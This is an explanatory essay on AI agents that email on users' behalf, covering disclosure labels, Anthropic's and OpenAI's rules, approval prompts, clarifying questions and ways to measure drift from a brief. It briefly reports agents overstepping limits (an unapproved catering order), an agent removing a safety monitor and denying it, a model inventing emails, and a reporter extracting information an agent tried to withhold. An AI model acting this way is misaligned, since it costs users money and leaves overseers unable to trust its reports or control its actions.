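The easiest way to disclose that AI wrote a message is to add a line of text. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced an email he had received signed "Tenner (the agent)". Another email in the same post opened with a delivery note containing a web address for verifying the sender and a statement that replies would reach the sender. The statement about replies is useful because a recipient who writes back "please check this with your boss" should know whether the boss will see it.

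The wording of the notice matters more than its format. The European Commission considers a vague reference to an "assistant" insufficient, and also a notice that appears only in a product's terms and conditions. It gives the example of an AI label at the top of an email, where the recipient sees it before acting. The notice to Usman could have read: "Matt's AI agent is answering for him. He hasn't seen this message." This is more useful than "an AI agent" because it identifies Matt as the user and makes clear that he hasn't personally agreed to anything.

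A longer explanation of how AI was used may lower trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* tested labels on news articles with 40 readers. Trust fell only when the label described the use of AI in detail, but readers checked sources more often even with a one-line label. The sample was small and news isn't personal correspondence, but a label on an agent's message should aim for the same result as the one-line label, more checking without much loss of trust.

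An agent can also have its own email address. In Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent*, a reporter describes being emailed by an agent called Gaskell about a technology event that seven agents were organising under three people's supervision. Gaskell's separate identity made it clear whom the reporter was questioning, but didn't prevent it from disclosing information it had tried to withhold. It refused to list the other journalists it had contacted, then revealed their names when the reporter asked for its activity logs. Another agent on the team lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval. Withdrawing access is easier when the agent has its own account, because the user's email keeps working.

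But a separate address discloses little if the name on it sounds human. Axios' *Meet Octavius Fabrius, the AI agent who applied for 278 jobs* (2026) describes an agent with its own email address and LinkedIn profile. Someone glancing at an application from Octavius Fabrius might take the agent for a person with an unusual name. An address such as "matt.agent@" would be clearer, although some recipients would treat it as spam.

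Software can add a machine-readable mark without changing how the message looks, either by hiding a statistical pattern in the choice of words or by attaching information to the file. Under the Commission's guidance, providers must offer a way to detect the mark, but the recipient has to decide to check. Few people would run a six-line email through a detector, and a text that short has few words to hide a pattern in. A mark also can't show whether the user read the message, because the AI adds it when it produces the text.

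| Form | What the recipient learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Line at the top or in the signature | Whatever the wording covers, including that nobody has read the message | People may miss it at the bottom, and users may delete it |
| Separate sender address | That the message didn't come from the user's own account | A human-sounding name hides the agent |
| Machine-readable mark | That AI generated the text, if the recipient checks | No sign of whether anyone reviewed it |

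These forms work best together. Email programs could read the mark and display a short notice themselves, so that the user couldn't simply delete it. But to distinguish a reviewed message from an unread one, they would also need a record of whether the user opened the draft before it went out, which only the sending software has.

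## Developers' rules for writing on a user's behalf, and when agents check first

A label can warn Dana that nobody read a message before it was sent, but the agent's developer influences whether the agent sends such messages and what it writes in them. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic published it on 21 January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026.

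The companies differ in how far they rely on rules. Anthropic says specific rules make a model easier to predict and test, but a model may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. It keeps strict rules for a few high-stakes matters and otherwise relies on Claude's judgement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the contrast with OpenAI has grown. His *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) describes the new version as still a set of principles and rules of action. Both companies write mostly about models in general, so readers have to infer their position on emails in a user's name from passages on intent, side effects and honesty.

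### Working out what the user wants

Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally", and to consider the goal behind a request and standards the person hasn't stated. In the Dana example, the goal is presumably to keep Thursday free, and an unstated standard is that the message shouldn't be rude. Promising Dana a draft by Wednesday is too liberal a reading because it serves neither.

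OpenAI now puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says this is because models are taking more consequential actions and will meet situations that their instructions don't address. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, and cover several readings of an ambiguous one if it can. A model can do that in a chat by offering two versions of a paragraph, but an agent can't send someone two versions of the same email, so it has to choose one or ask the user.

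OpenAI also limits how far GPT may go in guessing what a user wants. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat the decision it predicts as one the user has already made. An agent that quietly softens "tell Sam no, and that's final" to "not at this time" makes this mistake, even if it's right that the user would prefer the gentler email tomorrow.

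The October revision has new guidance on using what the model already knows about someone. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a user who asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message shouldn't mention a pregnancy the user disclosed in another conversation. The pregnancy may well be the reason for the change, so the agent can consider it when choosing a restaurant without telling the colleagues. Mowshowitz adds that the model should not let such background override the details of the request, or generalise too much from it. A user who usually apologises when cancelling may have a reason not to apologise to Dana.

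OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules at the same time. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that style should depend more on what users prefer. This is an improvement for messages sent in a user's name, since a message to Dana should be in the user's style rather than OpenAI's.

### Side effects and actions that are hard to undo

Sending an email affects someone outside the chat, which OpenAI calls a side effect. The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to consider before acting whether the action might have effects that the user doesn't expect or hasn't allowed. If so, the model should normally pause for confirmation. It should also take special care over effects that are hard to reverse.

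By March 2026, OpenAI was describing the agent's task as a balance between filling in missing details and controlling side effects (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). When an agent writes messages, the detail it fills in is often itself the side effect, like the promise to send Dana a draft.

The October 2026 version moves this principle from the "root" level, which users can't override, to the user level, where they can override it explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports that Claude Opus thought it made no practical difference, given what users could already authorise. How much this matters depends largely on what counts as explicit. "Deal with my inbox" probably isn't an explicit instruction to ignore side effects, but a developer might argue that choosing "Allow Always" in a permission prompt is. Matt Robb chose it without realising that it covered giving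 out his address.

Askell and colleagues recognise that stopping for an answer can hold up a long task, and suggest that Claude find ways to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that people can easily see and reverse. They want special caution before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. Sending an email is also hard to reverse, since the user can't make Dana forget it, but a model might treat it as routine because it doesn't destroy anything the way deleting a folder does. The model can keep its choice reversible by leaving the message as a draft.

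### An excuse the agent has no reason to believe

Suppose the user types "tell Dana I'm ill and can't do Thursday", but nothing in the mailbox or calendar suggests that the user is ill. Is the agent lying to Dana if it writes this?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both allow a model to write words it wouldn't assert itself. Askell and colleagues apply Claude's honesty rules only to its sincere assertions, which excludes persuasive essays and role-play that a user has set up. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, uses Anthropic's term "performative assertions" for cases such as playing devil's advocate or another character. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules likewise allowed a model to answer in a particular voice at the user's request. These exceptions are easy to defend when everyone involved knows that Claude is writing as someone else, but here the user knows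 and Dana doesn't.

Both companies also protect people who aren't users. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with, even with white lies. They list not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf among the standards of a good professional. Under OpenAI's narrower 2025 rule, a model dealing with others for a user shouldn't state falsehoods that the user hasn't specifically authorised. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the older rule is still a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach.

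These rules give different answers depending on what the user typed and what the agent knows.

| Brief | What the agent knows | Claude's constitution (January 2026) | Model Spec (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell Dana I'm ill" | Nothing either way | Pass it on | Pass it on |
| "Tell Dana I'm ill" | The calendar shows a concert on Thursday | Unclear | Probably pass it on, since the user authorised the claim |
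| "Give Dana some excuse" | No real reason for the absence | Unclear | Unclear, since the user authorised an excuse but chose none |
| "Tell Dana I can't do Thursday" | No real reason for the absence | Give no excuse | Give no excuse |

A user who says they are ill shouldn't normally have to prove it to an agent, just as people don't normally owe their secretary proof of illness. An agent that demanded proof would be very irritating. Most of what users say about their own lives won't appear in their mailbox, so a lack of evidence there isn't a reason to disbelieve them.

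The concert gives the agent only slight reason to doubt the excuse, since the ticket might be for somebody else or the user might be too ill to go. If Claude knew the excuse was false, its rules would conflict. The statement is the user's rather than Claude's, the user is entitled to run their own life, and the lie may do Dana little harm. But a professional who doesn't deceive third parties for a client wouldn't send it. OpenAI's 2025 rule makes the case easier to settle because it leaves the decision to the user, though to Dana's disadvantage.

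OpenAI's rule is harder to apply to "Give Dana some excuse." The user has plainly authorised some kind of falsehood, but an agent might choose a late plumber or a dying grandmother, and neither is clearly "specifically authorised". Anthropic may not accept even a vague excuse such as "something has come up", because Askell and colleagues also rule out creating false impressions with technically true statements. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Excuses to colleagues are common and would have made a good example.

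Who sends the message ought to matter, too. If Claude drafts the excuse and the user sends it, the user has told Dana the lie and Claude's role resembles a ghostwriter's. If Claude sends it autonomously and then answers Dana's reply, Claude does seem to be interacting with her. Neither company says clearly how much this matters. When the agent believes the excuse is false, handing over a draft is a sensible compromise, because the user then has to read the lie and choose to tell it. The rules are clearer if Dana writes back and sincerely asks whether she is talking to an AI, because Claude must not deny it.

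### How well models follow these rules

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied with an earlier version of OpenAI's Spec in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These are averages over many subjects, from conflicting instructions to sensitive topics, so they don't show how often a model writes an unauthorised excuse. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version either. A week before the revision, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

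Anthropic has the same difficulty. In its February 2026 tests, only weeks after it published the constitution, Claude Opus 4.6 invented emails it was supposed to forward. OpenAI has since worked on a related weakness, and its *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update on how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The instruction "Forward Priya's quote" contains a false premise if Priya never sent a quote.

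### Who approves the message

Approval settings can catch mistakes even when the model misjudges what it is allowed to say. Some products only write drafts, some ask for approval of each message, and some let the agent send messages on its own.

| Product | Who decides that a message goes out |
|---|---|
| Gmail's "Help me write" | The user, who sends every draft |
| Gemini Spark | The user, since Google has promised no automatic sending |
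| ChatGPT agent, at its launch in July 2025 | The user, who had to supervise critical tasks such as sending email |
| Claude in Gmail | The user for each message, or Claude if the user has turned approval off |
| Muse on Facebook Marketplace | The user once, or Muse after "Allow Always" |

Claude gained the option to send emails autonomously in August 2026. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* notes that the feature covers new emails, replies and forwarding. The entry classes it as a hazard because nobody had yet reported any harm. Forwarding deserves the most caution of the three because it can show a person's words to someone they weren't meant for, whereas a reply usually goes to people already in the conversation.

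OpenAI was more cautious when it launched ChatGPT agent. It said the agent would ask permission before consequential actions such as purchases, and the user had to keep watching while it sent email. This supervision lets the user stop a bad message, but it also removes much of the benefit of delegating. Users can also add their own standing rules. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests some for a newer ChatGPT agent.

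Agents now commonly ask users for approval just before taking an action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products in April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve individual actions, 16 let them limit what the agent could access, and 14 let them write rules for it. None had an AI system check each action against the user's original request, although researchers have published several mechanisms for doing so.

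Wang and colleagues think companies converged on human approval because they learned from experience that it is more reliable. That may be part of the explanation, but approval prompts are also easy to build, and a company can point to the user's click when something goes wrong. Most of the products the researchers name, such as Claude Code and Cursor, are tools for programmers, who may be better at judging a proposed action than someone answering email on a phone.

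They acknowledge that one programming task can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and that users become "OK-button machines". They compare this to web browsers, where people click through more than 90% of some security warnings without reading them. Users can avoid the prompts by choosing "always allow", but these permissions only expand, because the products have no sound way to narrow them. A Marketplace permission that covered one buyer, or expired when the item sold, would have been safer for Robb and required no more clicks that day.

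In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still supervising it, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. This works for code because a programmer can usually change it back, but a user who steps in after an agent has sent an email is too late to stop it.

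Written rules spare users some of the clicking to approve an agent's actions, but they suit some problems better than others. Wang and colleagues point out that software can check a precise rule without guessing at anyone's intentions. A precise rule like "Never email anyone outside my contacts" would stop an agent from writing to a stranger, but the agent would have to interpret "Never promise anything I wouldn't promise" with the same judgement that led it to make the promise.

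### Do agents ask when a brief is vague?

In 2024, researchers were mainly worried that models didn't ask. Qian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me More!*, described agents that achieve "fake success", meaning that they appear to finish a task but miss what the user wanted. They built a test called IN3 (Intention-in-Interaction) in four steps:

1. GPT-4 expanded a set of human-written tasks into more than 1,300, such as "Locate the best yoga class in my city".
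2. People, helped by GPT-4's suggestions, marked each task as vague or clear.
3. For each vague task, they listed the missing details and rated their importance from 1 to 3. The yoga task lacks the city, rated 3, and a criterion for "best", rated 2.
4. The researchers set aside 108 tasks for testing, 95 of them vague, and had models question a user about them.

The open models they tried were poor at detecting missing details. They then trained a small model, Mistral-Interact, on conversations in which one copy of GPT-4 played the user and another asked questions one at a time, each with possible answers. The trained model correctly classified tasks as vague or clear more than 85% of the time and recovered over 70% of the most important missing details.

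The first figure is less impressive than it sounds because 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague, so a model that called every task vague would have been right 88% of the time. IN3 can test whether a model finds missing details, but its 13 clear tasks are too few to provide much evidence of whether the model avoids unnecessary questions. The vague tasks lacked 3.7 details on average, and fewer than a fifth of those details had the highest rating. An agent that asked about all of them would be tiresome, and most of its questions would be about preferences.

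In later experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, letting agents ask for missing information in software engineering tasks raised their success rate by up to 74%. This is a relative gain, such as a rise from 20% to about 35%. The models made good use of the answers they got, but they had trouble telling vague instructions from clear ones and didn't reliably ask when they needed to.

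Choosing the right question is a separate skill. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested it with problems that each lacked exactly one necessary fact. Models did well on school mathematics, but on logic and planning problems they picked the right question only 40% to 50% of the time. Newer models may well do better. Emails are harder in one respect, because an instruction like "tell Dana I can't do Thursday" could be missing several facts, most of which don't matter.

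By 2026, agents in real use were asking for clarification fairly often. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for it more than twice as often as people interrupted the agent. This shows that a model can learn to stop and ask, though the rate doesn't show whether it asked the right questions.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

The October 2025 Model Spec told the model to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the time and trouble of asking. As a formula, the agent should ask when

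*p* × *c* > *a*

where *p* is the chance that its guess is wrong, *c* is the cost of a wrong guess and *a* is the cost of asking. The numbers in the following examples are invented. Both assume that a question takes a minute of the user's attention, worth 50p, and that the agent has a 20% chance of guessing wrong.

Sam suggests lunch on Friday at 12:30 or 1:00, and the user types "say yes to Sam". The agent sees a meeting that ends at 12:15 and would choose 1:00. If the user preferred 12:30, correcting the time with a second message to Sam would take three minutes and cost £1.50. With a 20% chance that the guess is wrong, the expected cost of guessing is 30p. Asking would cost 50p, so the agent should reply without asking.

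A user selling a sofa listed at £400 types "make the buyer an offer", and the agent would offer £350. If the user wouldn't have gone below the listed price, the mistake costs £50. At a 20% chance of that, the expected cost of guessing is £10, so the agent should ask.

Dividing *a* by *c* gives the chance of error above which asking is worthwhile, which is 33% for lunch and 1% for the sofa. A model may be unable to estimate precisely how likely it is to be wrong, but with a threshold of 1% a rough estimate will do, because almost any real doubt is enough to justify asking. The agent mainly has to detect that it is about to make a price offer, which is much easier than estimating its own reliability.

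An agent deciding whether to check with its user first should consider what other people could lose from a mistake, because if it counts only its user's losses, it will check too rarely. When Muse accepted Usman's offer, Robb stood to lose only five dollars, but Usman's family crossed the city for nothing.

The formula also assumes that asking prevents the mistake. Asking users to approve a whole draft often doesn't, because they let through text that has drifted from what they meant. One well-chosen question can protect them better. If users catch a mistake with probability *q*, review is worthwhile only when *p* × *q* × *c* > *a*. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent has wrongly dropped the "probably" from "I probably can't do Thursday", and that the mistake would cost £5. If a user skimming the draft has a 20% chance of noticing, review saves 30p on average and costs 50p. If the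 agent instead asks "is Thursday definitely off?", nearly every user will answer correctly, and the question saves about £1.50 for the same 50p.

Users are likely to answer frequent questions carelessly, just as they do frequent approval prompts. The agent can ask its minor questions together if nobody is waiting for the replies, and interrupt the user only for questions that can't wait.

An agent can sometimes leave out a missing detail instead of guessing it or asking the user. If a user asks the agent to email Dana that they'll miss Thursday but gives no reason, the agent can write the email without one. The email may seem a little curt, but Dana can always ask why.

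## Measuring how far a message drifts from its brief

To decide when an agent should ask rather than guess, its developer needs to know how often its guesses are wrong. For messages, this means comparing what the agent wrote with what the user meant. In November 2025, Rafi and colleagues proposed ways to measure this for LAAC ("LLM as a Communicator"), their system that interviews senders.

### How LAAC works and how often it drifted

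LAAC divides the job among three agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude:

1. The Interview Agent questions the sender. For an email, it would ask about the background, what the recipient needs to do and what else depends on it.
2. The Extraction Agent turns the interview into a structured record.
3. The Query Agent answers recipients' questions from the record. It should admit when the record doesn't contain an answer.

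Coverage is the share of the original document's key concepts that appear in the record. Omission is the share of the interview's key concepts that are missing from the record, and addition is the share of the record's concepts that appear in neither the interview nor the original document. To measure repeatability, Rafi and colleagues run the Extraction Agent on the same interview several times and compare the records.

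Researchers tested LAAC on five published computer science papers, using a procedure in which an expert plays each paper's author in an interview. When the Extraction Agent processed one interview ten times, a limitation stated in the interview appeared in only seven of the records. The researchers had deliberately varied how much randomness the model used, so a product with fixed settings might be more consistent. They also asked the Query Agent 50 questions. Its answers were accurate 82% of the time when the record contained the answer, and it made up a plausible answer 31% of the time when the record didn't.

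These are small numbers. If a third of the 50 questions were unanswerable, the agent invented about five answers. Rafi and colleagues also intend LAAC for emails but didn't test any. An agent that works from a short brief probably adds more than LAAC did, because a user who types "tell Dana I can't do Thursday" supplies far less information than someone answering detailed questions about a finished paper.

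### Scoring a message unit by unit

The same approach can work for messages if the units are small enough to check one at a time.

1. Split the message into units, each containing a single claim or commitment. Count apologies as units too, but ignore greetings.
2. Split the brief in the same way.
3. Label each unit of the message. It is *stated* if it appears in the brief, and *implied* if the brief and the context make it clear that the user wants to convey it. It is *unsupported* if neither gives good reason to include it. It is *contradicted* if it conflicts with the brief, or makes a point firmer or weaker than the user did.
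4. Count the units of the brief that the message leaves out altogether.

The rates are then:

- addition rate = unsupported units ÷ all units in the message
- alteration rate = contradicted units ÷ all units in the message
- omission rate = missing units ÷ all units in the brief

If the user says "I probably can't do Thursday" and the agent drops the "probably", that counts as an alteration. It doesn't count as an omission as well, because the message still covers the point.

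People will disagree most about what a brief implies. *In With the Old* (2026), a study of AI-drafted documents, didn't count a detail as invented if it followed directly from a stated fact, as financial loss follows from a missing laptop. That rule is reasonable for a document meant to argue a case, but someone telling a friend about the laptop may not want to mention money.

True details from the mailbox or calendar, like the appointment with the oncologist, need labels too. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) has models label such details as necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. In one example, a user wants to tell their family about a friend's new job, and the available details include the friend's job title and $120,000 salary. A scorer could treat necessary and helpful details as implied and the rest as unsupported.

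Here is the Dana message, scored assuming the user's calendar is empty on Thursday and nothing in the mailbox mentions a draft.

| Unit | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I can't make it on Thursday | Stated | It is the whole of the brief |
| I have a prior engagement | Unsupported | The calendar shows none |
| I'm so sorry to let you down | Unsupported | Nothing shows that the user had agreed to Thursday |
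| I'd be glad to meet next week instead | Unsupported | The user didn't ask for another date |
| I'll send you the draft by Wednesday | Unsupported | Neither the brief nor the mailbox mentions a draft |

The agent added four of the five units, so the addition rate is 80%. The message includes the brief's only unit, so the omission rate is zero. The brief arguably implies a plain "sorry", since most people apologise when they cancel. A scorer who accepted the whole apology for that reason would get an addition rate of 60%, so one debatable label changes the rate by 20 percentage points in a message this short.

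### A lower rate can mean a worse message

Suppose the agent had written only "I can't make it on Thursday. I am leaving the project." One of the two units is an addition, so the addition rate is 50%, well below the first message's 80%. But most users would much rather send the first message, because this one may lead Dana to tell her manager and start looking for a replacement.

The problem comes from counting every unit equally, as did the research from which this kind of scoring developed. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had AI models write biographies, split each one into "atomic facts" and checked these against Wikipedia. They chose small units because a single sentence often mixes truth and error. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences were partly right and partly wrong. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia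 supports, and ChatGPT averaged 58%. If "supported" covers both stated and implied units, the Dana message scores 20%.

FActScore and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, rest on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies but not for messages, because people will dispute what a brief implies, a resignation matters more than an apology, and a mailbox may contain two different dates for the same meeting. Min and colleagues also point out that their score ignores omissions, so a model can improve it by writing less. An empty message to Dana would add nothing, so the omission rate is needed too.

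Min and colleagues compare their atomic facts to the "content units" that Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau used in 2004 to evaluate summaries. In that method, a unit counted for more if more people had included it in their own summaries of the same text. Something similar could help decide what a brief implies. If ten people expand the Dana brief and eight apologise, the brief probably implies an apology. The agent shouldn't write that the user is resigning from the project if none of the ten did.

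How often people would include a unit doesn't show how much harm it could do, so a score for drift also needs weights based on consequences. Weighted drift could be

*D* = the sum of *w* over every added, altered or omitted unit,

where *w* reflects how much trouble the unit could cause and how hard it would be to correct. With invented weights of 1 for the apology, 3 each for the engagement and the offer, and 8 for the promise, the first Dana message scores 15. If leaving the project has a weight of 50, the second message scores 50. *D* is a total rather than a share because an agent could otherwise hide a bad addition among harmless sentences. Eight more accurate units would cut the resignation message's addition rate from 50% to 10% but leave *D* at 50.

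A total has its own flaw, since fifty needless apologies would count as much as an invented resignation. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft test of email agents, avoids this problem by marking some checks as critical. An agent that fails a critical check fails the whole task. For messages, the critical checks might cover invented promises, prices and resignations.

Medical records show why average quality isn't enough. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital administration, describes a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted clinical notes. Reviewers found omissions in 18% of the notes and invented material in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found errors that could have caused serious or imminent harm if nobody had corrected them. A hospital would want to know the last figure even if the other two were much lower.

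### Other ways to measure drift

Researchers have used several other measures, most of them quicker than labelling units by hand.

| Measure | What it compares | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Two texts' positions in a numerical representation of meaning | Small changes that matter a lot |
| Word-distribution divergence | How often each word occurs in two sets of texts | Who did what to whom |
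| Edit distance | The characters that differ between two texts | Whether the difference matters |
| Blind readers' impressions | How strangers see the writer with and without AI | Invented facts about someone they don't know |
| User's approval | The draft with what the user will accept | Drift that the user overlooks or comes to like |
| Round trip | The brief with a second reader's reconstruction of it | Additions that the reader leaves out |
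| Unit scoring | Each claim or commitment with the brief | Tone spread across the whole message |

Changing "I can't do Thursday" to "I can do Thursday" reverses the meaning but removes only two characters, so the edit distance is tiny. Edit distance is more useful for measuring how much users change a draft. The writers in Röttger's study made few edits, and these were mostly so small that the median similarity between the AI's paragraph and the edited one was 0.96, where 1 means identical. But the similarity score doesn't show how much the paragraphs needed changing.

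Comparing word distributions can miss a change in meaning, since "Sam told Dana" and "Dana told Sam" contain the same words. It also requires a lot of text, so a company could use it to find out whether its agent makes thousands of users sound alike, but it reveals very little about one email.

An embedding distance is hard to interpret by itself, because any full message will be some distance from a six-word brief. Abdulhai and colleagues handled a similar problem by comparing the models' revisions with the students' own revisions of the same essays. The equivalent for messages would be to have the user write the full message too, then compare how far the user's version and the agent's version are from the brief.

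In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) checked how well such general measures detect damage to documents. They wrote software that splits 52 kinds of document into parts and compares the parts. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. The software treats 200 grams of butter and 0.2 kilograms as the same, but heavily penalises a change from 200 grams to 800.

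Laban and colleagues then compared general measures with these scores on nearly 10,000 documents. In the harder cases, where the damaged document was about as long as the original, edit distance and one kind of embedding had a rank correlation of only about 0.40 with the detailed scores (1 would mean identical rankings). Edit distance tended to penalise harmless rewording, while embeddings gave too high a score to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. These documents were much longer than most emails, but embeddings might miss an invented promise in a polite message for the same reason.

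Unit scoring can also miss tone, because an email can keep every claim and still sound cold. Researchers who care about tone will need readers' ratings too. Some of those readers should know the user, since a stranger can't tell whether the user would ever write "I'm so sorry to let you down".

### Asking a second reader to reconstruct the brief

In a round-trip test, an agent expands a brief into a message, and a second reader who hasn't seen the brief tries to reconstruct it from the message. If the reader gets it right, the message has at least kept the main point.

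Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, did this with opinions. They gave a model one of 112 propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote a short argument, and a fresh copy of it then tried to identify the position. Their main measure is the average chance of recovering the original position. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the chances for the five positions, from "agree strongly" down, give

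(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) ÷ 5 = 0.593.

Random guessing would score 0.2, and none of the nine models scored above 0.7 with ordinary prompts. GPT-5.4 nearly always preserved strong opinions, but it usually changed mild ones, most often into the strong version of the same opinion. Telling the model to check its work like an impartial reviewer, and letting it reason for longer, raised the score to 0.775.

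A wrong reconstruction may come from the writer or the reader. To tell which, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether "the use of AI should be abandoned". For each of the 20 arguments meant to express mild agreement, most of the people saw disagreement, so the model had written them wrongly. When the original position was mild disagreement, the AI reader consistently saw strong disagreement but the human majority didn't, so that error came from the reading. This part of the study covered only one proposition, and an unusual one to give an AI model, but it shows why at least some of the second readers should be human.

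A round trip is easiest to score when there is one right answer. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) had models turn mathematical expressions into word problems and back, then used algebra software to check whether the result was equivalent to the original. If the word problem was ambiguous, no reader could reliably recover the expression. Similarly, if an agent writes "Thursday" when the user meant Thursday of next week, the recipient can't reliably tell which Thursday the user meant.

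Round trips are much worse at finding additions. Laban and colleagues used them to test document editing by having models make a change and then reverse it. They excluded changes that only add text, because a model could reverse those by deleting the new text. The Dana message would have a similar problem. A sensible reader asked for the instruction behind it would answer "tell Dana you can't do Thursday", leaving out the excuse and the promise. The reconstruction would be perfect even though four of the message's five units were additions. It would be better to ask the reader what Dana now believes about the user and what she expects the user to do. The answer "send a draft by Wednesday" would reveal the promise, which is the most serious addition.

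### What tests of email agents score

EmailBench's results suggest that an agent can operate a mailbox without doing what the user asked, though the benchmark doesn't seem to provide a fidelity score. It gives agents 206 tasks in a simulated mailbox and calendar. The best of the eight model set-ups tested, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of them. Some tasks needed tools or data that the agents didn't have, but leaving out the 54 tasks that the researchers identified as affected lowers the pass rate to 28.3%. Even so, 99.7% of Sonnet's calls to the email software completed without an error.

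But EmailBench tests very little of what the agent writes to other people. Of its 258 fixed checks, only two concern sent messages. Most of the others look for particular words in the agent's answer to the user or for changes in the mailbox, such as a new folder. Singh and colleagues also have a model grade the work, partly for invented details, but it judges whether the agent completed the task and doesn't check each claim in a message.

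*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) suggests a reason for this gap. Existing tests usually treat the user and the person the agent talks to as the same person, so an agent that pleases its conversation partner scores well. Muse might have scored well on such a test because it pleased Usman by accepting $10.

Other tests cover part of the problem:

- *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) has agents negotiate for a user and turns the duties of a legal representative into events that software can check, such as exceeding the agent's authority or revealing the user's limit. It reports false claims separately, so they don't stop a negotiation from counting as a "faithful success".
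- *Lost in the Request* (2026) rewords the user's questions about emails and has a model check that each version asks for the same information. This protects the meaning of the request but doesn't test a message to somebody else.
- *PersonaMail* (2026) has users specify the tone they want before the AI drafts an email. This raised the average length of their first instructions from 112 words to 172, and users rated the drafts higher. A draft can be good, though, and still contain something the user didn't mean.
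- *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) scores AI-written emails by how closely they resemble the author's real ones. An invented excuse in the author's usual style could score well.

None of these starts with a user's short brief and scores every claim and commitment in the message that goes out.

### When the user hasn't decided what to say

Unit scoring needs a correct answer to compare the message with. Rafi and colleagues used published papers for this, and Liu and colleagues assigned the opinions themselves. A user who types six words may have no view yet on whether to suggest another date, so it's hard to say whether "I'd be glad to meet next week" matches their intent.

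In a study by Röttger and colleagues, 52.1% of the writers who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own said it reflected their opinion better. The AI may have expressed what they had meant all along, or it may have changed their minds. Asking them afterwards can't settle which, because by then they have read the draft.

The problem is smaller for facts than for feelings and plans. The user either has a prior engagement on Thursday or doesn't, and reading a draft won't change that. Researchers can often ask about facts at any time, but if they want to know whether the user meant to apologise or offer a new date, they have to ask before the user sees the draft.

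Even then, a question such as "do you want to suggest another date?" may lead the user to start thinking they should. Researchers should therefore offer "I hadn't thought about it" as an answer and score those units separately. Counting them as faithful would reward the agent for deciding on the user's behalf, while counting them all as drift would penalise it for suggestions that users welcome.

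### Can a model do the scoring?

Labelling units by hand is slow, and Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each biography labelled. Their annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on which AI system wrote the text. Annotators would probably agree less often on what a brief implies, because they can't look that up in Wikipedia.

Models are cheaper judges than people, but less reliable. In Laban's comparison, GPT-5.4 did better than the other general measures, but its correlation with the detailed scores was only 0.474 in the harder cases, and it also scored documents too highly when they looked right. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to identify the position in an argument, it matched the human majority 47% of the time, while individual people did so 74% of the time. Each person's own vote counted towards the majority, which slightly raises the human figure. Newer models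 may judge better, but developers should compare their judgments with people's before relying on them.

Asking the judge smaller questions seems to help. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of judging the outcome of an agent's work. When models chose the overall label directly, agreement between them was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they judged single items and a fixed rule combined the answers, agreement rose to 0.81. For the Dana message, "does the brief mention a draft?" is therefore a better question than "is this message faithful?" But two models can agree and both be wrong, particularly if both are biased toward polite offers.

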